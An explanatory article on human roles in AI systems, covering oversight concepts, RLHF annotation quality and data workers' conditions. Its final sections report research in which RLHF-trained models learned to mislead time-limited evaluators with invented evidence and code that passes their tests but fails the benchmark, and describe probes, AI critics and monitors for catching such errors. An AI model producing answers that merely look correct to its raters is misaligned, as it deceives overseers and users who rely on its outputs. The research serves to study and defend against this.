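# Humans in the loop of AI: trainers, explainers, governors and users as safeguards

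## Who are the humans in the loop, and what makes one of them a safeguard?

A human in the loop is a person whose input an AI system needs, in training or in use, before it can continue. Companies and lawmakers often treat such a person as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. The term covers four very different roles. Trainers prepare data, write model answers or grading criteria, or rate the outputs that developers use to train a model. Explainers make a system's workings or limits understandable to others. Governors, such as boards, safety committees, auditors and regulators, decide whether and how anyone may build, release or withdraw a system. Users work with the finished product, as professionals taking its advice or as members of the public.

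### One chatbot, from raw text to daily use

A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees and refunds will probably buy access to another company's model instead of training its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of such a system into six stages.

First, the developer's staff and hired data workers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. During pre-training, the model then repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and no person reviews the individual adjustments. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave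 like an assistant.

Trainers do most of their work in the third stage, post-training. They write sample answers for the model to imitate. They also rate its outputs so that the developer can train it to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage takes a lot of labour, although developers increasingly save some of it by using algorithm-generated (synthetic) data. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Explainers work alongside the tests. Some researchers study the model's internal workings, and other staff write the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, abilities and risks at release. A safety committee or an executive, acting as governor, reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

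In the remaining stages, the model becomes a product. The developer or the bank adds a chat window, access to the bank's fee schedule and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful messages. The bank becomes the deployer when it offers the system to customers, and its managers also become governors because they can switch it off. The developer and the bank then collect users' feedback and make changes.

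Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to dispute a charge, when the bank allows only 30. A trainer may have rated a similar answer months earlier, without access to the bank's rules. The system card may report how often the model invents facts on average, and the release committee may have read that figure. Only the customer, or a clerk who checks the draft, sees this answer. Either of them can reject it in seconds, but the next customer will get the same wrong deadline unless somebody reports the error and somebody else acts on the report.

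| Role | When it acts | What it sees | What it can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Before release and at later updates | Single answers, usually away from the setting in which people will use them | The model's general tendencies, through many ratings together | Weeks to months |
| Explainer | During testing, after release, and inside products that show explanations | Model internals, test results, patterns across many answers | What the other three roles know | Seconds for a built-in explanation, months for research |
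| Governor | When someone proposes to build, release, restrict or withdraw a system | Test summaries, audits, incident reports | Whether people can use the system, and on what terms | Usually days to years; hours in an emergency |
| User | Each time the system produces something | One output and the case at hand | What happens in that case; the model itself only through feedback | Seconds to minutes |

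The times in the table are approximate, but they show a trade-off between speed and reach. A user can correct one case immediately, while trainers and governors affect everyone's cases but take much longer. Other lists divide the roles differently. NIST's *Appendix A*, the US standards agency's inventory of AI tasks, groups end users with system integrators and evaluators because they all help put a system into service.

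The names "trainer" and "explainer" began as job titles. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, Wilson, Daugherty and Morini-Bianzino (2017) drew on an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies using or testing AI to identify three new categories of work: trainers, explainers and sustainers. One kind of trainer, the "empathy trainer", would teach digital assistants to respond with compassion. Explainers would stand between technologists and business leaders. Sustainers would check that systems ran as designed and that somebody dealt promptly with unintended consequences. The sustainer's work overlaps with the governor's, but the 2017 description does not include authority to keep a system off the market. Users are not a category, presumably because using a product is not a new job. The World Economic Forum's *We often hear that AI will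 take our jobs* (2023) applied the same three names to work that language models might create.

Chopra (2017), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates?*, objected that machines could take over all three jobs. He argued that once a person had trained Koko, the empathy system in the original article, Koko would train Siri and Alexa. He was at least partly right, since algorithms now produce a lot of training material. But the forecast and the objection both concern employment, and neither settles whether a person in one of these jobs can notice a fault and act on it.

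### In, on and out of the loop

Part of the confusion about human safeguards comes from the word "loop", which three fields use for different things.

The oldest of these uses comes from controlling aircraft and industrial plants. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) traces the idea to the study of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process while operators give it occasional instructions and receive continuous information from it. The standard example is a pilot watching an autopilot. In this field, a person can be "out of the loop" while still sitting at the controls. After long monitoring, pilots may lose track of what the aircraft is doing, and over the years they may lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

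In debates about weapons, the terms describe how the machine works. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while a human operator oversees it and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. The same terms apply to the bank. A clerk who must approve each reply is in the loop, a supervisor who watches live conversations and can take over is on the loop, and a chatbot that answers at night with nobody watching is out of the loop.

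These labels can overstate how much control a person has. C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, gives its operator half a second to veto an action, according to the military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. Israel's Iron Dome has an operator in the loop, who must give the command to fire but has to decide almost immediately. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor has too little scope to supervise. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive called a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and still classed it as an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the policy. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same concern about speed from a Washington hearing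 in September 2026.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "human in the loop" to mean someone who helps a system learn. This includes people who label images for a vision system and, in Rahwan's example, anyone who marks an email as spam. That click helps the filter sort later messages, but the person clicking need not be guarding against anything. Rahwan distinguishes using people to improve a system from using them to regulate one. A credit system may refuse an adult because somebody mistyped her age, and an employee who sees her photograph can correct the decision. Besides preventing the error, the employee gives others someone to hold accountable. Rahwan also describes a limit on what a single governor can do. One expert can oversee a system whose goal nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely, but cannot settle whose values a news-ranking algorithm should serve.

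### How much the person's input can change

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a more exact measure than "in the loop" or "on the loop". They use the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation in which a program *T* at certain points sends a question to an outside source *f* and continues with the reply. Here *f* is the person, and *T*<sup>*f*</sup> is the behaviour of person and program together. A question counts as a "real query" only if different replies can lead to different final outputs. An emergency stop does not count, because it produces no output. They use the number of real queries to define three grades, which they illustrate with a route planner for drivers.

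- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Unless the person stops the program, *T*<sup>*f*</sup> yields the same result whoever *f* is.
- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one, at the end. The planner offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable, and the driver chooses.
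- **Involved interaction** involves more than one, with no limit fixed beforehand. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end by suggesting the train, or another day.

Mathematicians would call the first a total function, the second a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction.

These grades do not match the older labels. An Iron Dome operator who can only grant or withhold permission to fire is in the loop by the weapons definition, but seems to fall under trivial monitoring by this one. A committee that may only approve or reject a release is in the same position. "Trivial" is a technical term here, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a machine may be crucial to safety. They still prefer involved interaction, because it gives a person more chances to catch a fault before the final output.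 However, giving a person more points at which to redirect the program also makes it harder to predict what the program will do, or to explain afterwards how it reached its output.

That preference needs some caution, because the number of queries measures how many chances a person has to influence the result, not how good their answers are. For example, a driver who knows nothing about the roads can answer twenty questions badly.

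### What counts as oversight, and when it works

Oversight means watching an AI system in order to reduce harm, with the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. The aim is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

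Because the definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", organisations have to assign people to it and train them for it. A customer who happens to spot a wrong date is therefore not overseeing the chatbot. Most rating work in model training also falls outside the definition, since it shapes a model before anyone uses it.

Gaube and colleagues then distinguish the task from three layers of oversight around it, using the example of an AI tool for detecting bleeding in head CT scans.

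- In the **real-time** layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
- In the **systemic** layer, a system designer watches results across many scans for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and eventually retrains it.
- In the **compliance** layer, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

One person can have two roles. The radiologist is a user while reading scans with the tool, and becomes a real-time overseer when she overrides it. Her override protects one patient, but to protect later patients she has to report the pattern of errors to people who can change the tool or restrict its use. How much an organisation should expect of her also varies. The least demanding standard is that she can take over when the tool fails, a harder one is that she spots its errors, and the hardest is that she and the tool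 together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several AI models interact.

None of this guarantees that a particular overseer will succeed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that success requires meeting four conditions.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's ranking. A broken stop button and an objection that colleagues ignore by default are both "pseudo-options".

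**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the job.

**Self-control** means that the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails no matter how conscientious the supervisor is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

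**Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests. A person can fail this condition through malice, but a conflict of duties is probably a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranked lower.

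Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions together with moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This is a conceptual argument, and it comes close to being true by definition, because if an overseer misses a danger, we can always say that she lacked epistemic access. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. The list is most useful for locating a failure. Suppose the bank's clerk can edit any reply before it goes out, but has no access to the current refund rules, is eight hours into a shift and earns a bonus for every message cleared. She has causal power but falls short on the other three conditions, and a second approval button would not supply them.

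## How does a trainer's judgement get into a model, and how good is it?

The bank's customer never meets the trainers who helped shape its chatbot. A developer pools their judgements with thousands of others and uses the result to adjust a model. How well the trainers' judgement protects her therefore depends on what they know and how much of that knowledge remains after pooling.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides trainers' work into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling means identifying or sorting things, such as drawing a box around each person in a photograph. Evaluation means judging something, either against written criteria or by preference, as when a trainer picks the better of two chatbot replies. Production means making new data, such as a caption for a video or a sample answer for a chatbot to imitate.

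These tasks let a trainer pass on very different amounts of what she knows. If she writes a sample answer about disputed charges, she can include the correct deadline. If she compares two answers, she can only indicate which is better, even when both give the wrong deadline.

### Writing the criteria instead of the verdict

Much of the paid training work in 2026 is writing rubrics, lists of criteria that define a good answer to a particular request. For *You Could Be Next*, published by The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 trainers and found a long supply chain in which some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade chatbot answers or write the "golden output", the ideal answer. Some also write down every step they took to reach that answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can follow similar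 steps later.

Developers turned to rubrics because training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because software can automatically test whether code runs and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers use rubrics to try to build one.

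Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their models cannot yet handle. Trainers then have to invent "stumpers", requests that make the model fail, before they can write a rubric. In one type of project, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants spend days producing a hundred or more documents for an imaginary company, and a second team uses them to set problems for a model.

A rubric for the bank's chatbot might give four points for stating the 30-day limit, two for explaining where to send the dispute and one for politeness, and take away three for promising a refund. The developer can use the total as the reward in training. Only the author of the rubric has to know the bank's deadline, because a grader can look for the number 30 without knowing the rule. But if the author wrongly believes that the limit is 60 days, every careful grader will reward the wrong answer.

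### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons need more processing before a model can learn from them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps.

1. Trainers rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. If more than one trainer ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority vote.
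3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, which can then score any output, including outputs that no trainer has seen.
4. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, leave out the last two steps and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

The third step requires a rule that connects scores with choices. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

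P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the trainers' choices as closely as possible. If trainers prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

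This example uses invented percentages to show what happens when a developer counts every trainer's choice equally. Suppose answer A is right, while answer B is wrong but longer. Trainers who can check the facts choose A 95% of the time. Trainers who cannot check judge by appearance and choose A only 25% of the time. If 60% of the trainers cannot check, A wins 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 25% = 53% of the comparisons.

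| Trainers who cannot check | Comparisons won by A | Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | +2.94 |
| 60% | 53% | +0.12 |
| 70% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 100% | 25% | −1.10 |

When 60% of trainers cannot check the answers, the right answer still earns a higher reward than the wrong one, but it has lost nearly all of its lead. The wrong answer overtakes it at about 64%. At 70%, the reward model accurately predicts that trainers prefer the wrong answer, so the developer rewards the chatbot for being wrong.

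Hiring more people from the same pool does not help. With 70% unable to check, a majority of five randomly chosen trainers picks A about 43% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it only about 21% of the time. Large groups outperform individuals when the average member is right more than half the time, which is not the case here. If many comparisons have this pattern, the reward model may also learn to treat length as a sign of quality and give high scores to long answers on subjects that no trainer has rated.

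In the fourth step, small gaps can have large effects. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If training reaches the mathematical optimum, it multiplies the earlier odds of giving A rather than B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a gap of +0.12 multiplies those odds by about 3.3, while a gap of −0.16 divides them by about 5. So in this example, a ten-point change in the share of trainers who can check the facts reverses what the model tends to say. That share is likely to fall as models become more capable, and having another AI model do the rating creates other problems.

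### Whose judgement the ratings should express

The example assumes that one answer is correct and that the trainer's job is to find it. Many ratings concern tone, offence or politics, where it is less clear that there is one correct answer to find. Coyne argues that a trainer's judgement can have three kinds of standing, and that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

On the **extension** view, trainers apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. If the designers think a trainer got a case wrong, they have no reason to let her answer stand. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". They answered trainers' questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against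 an applicant for the trainer role.

On the **evidence** view, a trainer's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, even if they would have judged differently. The judgement may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it would find a joke offensive. Coyne classes Anthropic's early RLHF work under this view. In 2022 its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor.

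On the **authority** view, trainers have some right to decide because of who they are, not what they know. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single trainer has no such right, but a group might acquire it if it represents the population and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. One of Coyne's examples is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which the person using a classifier chooses which groups of annotators determine its output, and in what proportions.

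| View | Whom to choose | What to ask them | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | At least one person is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | A division of opinion that the data should preserve |
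| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

Answers A and B differ on a fact, so the evidence view fits here, and the developer should choose trainers who can check that fact. Giving everyone an equal vote would suit a question of public policy, but on a question of fact the wrong answer could win.

A developer that mixes the views can defeat its own purpose. Removing trainers who disagree with the designers makes sense under the extension view but spoils a sample of public opinion. Vague instructions cause a less obvious problem. OpenAI's trainers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to use the company's sense of those words, the public's or their own. If trainers interpret the words differently, the reward model learns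 from judgements made by different standards.

The mixture can also mislead outsiders. A company may claim that it deferred to experts or to the public when it selected and corrected trainers until they agreed with its staff. The trainers then seem partly responsible for a harmful output, although the company kept nearly all the control. Coyne sees an advantage in the extension view here, because it makes clear that the developer is responsible.

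Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality. Designers could decide on style, experts could check facts, a sample of the public could judge what is offensive, and a representative body could decide whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy. This seems sensible, though it costs more than a single procedure and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne accepts that this last decision raises the question of standing again.

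Developers often check ratings by measuring how much trainers agree. This is a reasonable test under extension or when the question is factual, but agreement does not show that the trainers are right. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, warn that people may misread a concept in the same way or follow the same ambiguous instruction. In the example above, three-quarters of the trainers who cannot check the answer agree on the wrong one.

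Harvey and colleagues trace bad annotations to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. The resulting annotations can look alike in a spreadsheet, but the causes need different remedies. For example, replacing a careless trainer does not help if the material she was given does not contain the answer.

### Whether a stable preference exists

Coyne's three views all assume that the trainer has a judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trainer often may not have one, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They can also disagree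 about what a criterion means, as when one trainer takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people in two existing datasets scored similar items consistently. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

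In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is less certain. The main analysis found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent.

One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The greeting scores hardly matter, since a person may have no view about a greeting and the inconsistency does the model little harm. The reactor scores are more worrying, because a developer would want a reliable answer. But most scores were steadier. On the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 71% of scores differed by 15 points or less and 17%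 by more than 30.

The researchers then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict, using a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen requests. Most people had ratios below 1, so their scores were more consistent than chance. Harm scores from the more consistent half of the group averaged 13.19 points higher than those from the less consistent half. If both halves contribute equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full 13.19 as the effect of filtering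 out inconsistent people.

In the most quoted result, filtering changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five people for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. In their more detailed account, they report 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half votes, but they do not show how the percentage follows from these numbers. Since either half alone changes some verdicts, part of the effect may come simply from asking fewer or different people.

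The ratio is also a flawed measure of unreliability because it compares scores for different requests within a theme. Someone who gives 10 to an innocent question about privacy and 95 to a plan for stalking a neighbour will look less consistent than someone who gives 90 to everything about privacy. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity, so the link doesn't show that stricter raters are better.

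Ghafouri and colleagues state several limits. Their test of wording used only seven pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which request in each pair should count as more harmful. The cut-offs of 15 and 30 points are conventional. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they accept that many ratings probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Both datasets also consist of numerical scores, while the formula above uses choices between two answers, and choosing can be easier than scoring.

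There is still good evidence that a single rating on a difficult moral question can be unreliable. Developers cannot easily avoid this through recruitment, because age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. But they can measure it cheaply by showing trainers 5–8% of items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

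### Who the trainers are and what they know

Developers now buy a lot of expertise. Dzieza reports that about 30,000 professionals work each week on the platform of Mercor, a data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies in the industry advertise for chefs, police sergeants, teachers and wildlife scientists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top pay of $150 an hour or more. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists judging whether a model's text is clear and accurate. On the evidence view, recruiting specialists is the right approach because they are more likely to notice that answer B is wrong.

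But an expert also needs time to check. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shrinking time limits and falling pay as projects went on. A retail specialist who wrote stumpers saw her target fall from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, gave her draft request to two chatbots and asked how to change it so that they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. The judgement the client paid for was therefore partly a chatbot's. Data companies forbid such use of chatbots, because they sell verified human expertise and because models can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated material.

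Other workers stayed within the limits by working unpaid. Chris (a pseudonym), a television writer, turned off the clock while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the target time. This may produce good data, but it hides from the client how long a careful answer takes.

A survey of lower-paid workers suggests that the problem extends beyond Mercor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid when no tasks were available. Both organisations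 campaign on behalf of such workers, and these figures are the workers' own assessments, not measured error rates. Even so, workers with too little time or training would probably struggle to compare two answers properly.

Trainers can be short of instructions as well as time. Chris recalled that when experienced professionals asked for guidance, managers sometimes replied with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". Workers who then judged wrongly risked losing their jobs. Telling trainers to use their own judgement might be defensible under Coyne's evidence view, but these workers faced the penalties of the extension view because they had to match a standard that nobody had explained.

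Trainers usually do not learn whose model they are training or for what purpose. Managers refer to "the client" and give projects code names. One man who marked the start and end of speech in audio clips could only guess that he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally. A trainer in this position cannot judge whether an answer suits the people who will use it. She also cannot easily represent the public's interests to a company whose name she does not know, so Coyne's authority view hardly applies to this kind of work.

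Projects also end without warning. Katya, a former journalist, had worked on her first Mercor project for two days when managers paused it, and a few days later they cancelled it. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor closed the project, then invited workers to do the same job for $16. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), wrote that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Such turnover probably lowers the quality of the work developers get, because people who leave after a few days don't get the chance to learn from their mistakes.

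Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. She added that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible. Data companies say the monitoring software is necessary to record hours and prevent cheating.

The way developers buy data explains part of this. They buy a batch, stop to see how it affects the model, and may then want something different or nothing more. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that clients withhold information from the companies, and the companies inevitably do the same to workers. Some workers do well under this system, including a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month.

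### Whether a trainer can raise the alarm

A trainer who notices that a model has given workable instructions for poisoning someone can give the answer the lowest score. If enough other trainers do the same, training will make such answers less likely. But her score goes into an average, and nobody has to read it. When 100 trainers compare two closely matched answers, one changed vote moves the gap between the answers' rewards by only about 0.04. If she is the only one who recognises the danger, her score may count against her, because a quality check based on agreement cannot distinguish a lone expert from a careless worker.

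A trainer can also tell somebody about a problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers both ran chat channels for difficult cases in their 2022 projects, so trainers there could at least reach people who worked on the model. Trainers at a data company may have much less access to such people. When Mercor moved the Instagram workers to the lower-paid project, it deleted the support and help channels and disabled direct messages, and the workers found no team leaders to ask.

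Trainers can protect their conscience by refusing a task, but this rarely stops the work. On Katya's second project, workers dropped whatever they were doing when new tasks arrived and rushed to take them before they ran out. Refusing can also put a trainer's work at risk. A lawsuit filed against Mercor in December 2025 alleges that one worker accepted a project without knowing he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked deactivation if he abandoned it.

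Speaking publicly is even harder for workers. One Mercor agreement allowed them to describe their jobs only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for "a top AI lab". Some workers were so afraid of breaching confidentiality that they invented code names for projects that already had them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also say that restrictive non-disclosure agreements make it harder for workers to speak about the systems they help to build.

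By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, such a trainer has little causal power and poor epistemic access. She is one of many people who can influence the model's general tendencies, but no step in the RLHF procedure lets her halt training or block a release. A developer could give her a way, separate from scoring, to report dangerous outputs to its safety staff. This would be of little use unless the developer also exempted the time she spends on reports from her productivity targets.

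## Can trainers still correct a model that knows more than they do?

As the example of answers A and B showed, training can reward an answer for looking correct when trainers cannot check it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

The example understates this problem because its wrong answer was equally convincing throughout. During training, a model produces many different wrong answers, and those that raters accept earn more reward than those they catch. The model therefore becomes more likely to make the kinds of mistakes that raters miss. This can happen even if nobody designed the model to deceive and it does not intend to.

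### Three minutes to read, ten minutes to test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this effect systematically with real evaluators and an ordinary training method. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score used in training, which is an easily computed prediction of that person's judgement. Training directly raises only the score.

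They used two tasks and models that were small even in 2024. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, while reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The benchmark counted a program as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

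Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

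| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors on the outputs produced after RLHF. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

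The evaluators' explanations show that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after RLHF the inventions were more relevant and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that programmers look for first. In one example, the later model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the evaluator could easily see where it went wrong.

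Wen and colleagues then trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually correct. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than before. Since the training method was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the trouble came mainly from the feedback.

The published description of the reading experiment's training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage, and the reward models' inputs don't include it either. If that description is complete, the chatbot was generating arguments about a text it had not been given, and the reward model could not check its quotations. Persuasion would then have been one of the few ways to increase the reward, so the experiment may overstate what happens when a model has access to its sources. The programming result doesn't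 have this problem, although its reward came from a simulation of human judgement.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, at finding faults in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, their probe did little better than guessing. A tool that detects planted deception may therefore miss the errors that ordinary training produces.

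### An AI critic beside the trainer

The programming evaluators worked without AI help, and Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. A developer has no reason to restrict its trainers this way. If another model flags that line 40 fails when a list is empty, the trainer only has to check that line instead of finding the fault herself.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, and the model learned to write critiques that people rated highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found errors in training data that people had marked as flawless.

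The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A contractor working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person still helped. But the critic had also learned from people's ratings, and a model trained to write convincing criticism could have the same fault as one trained to write convincing answers. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

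By 2026, AI reviewers were checking more work than people could check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to invent 1,601 training methods for making other models safer. One AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After each run, a third monitor searched the full record, including the agent's reasoning, for cheating.

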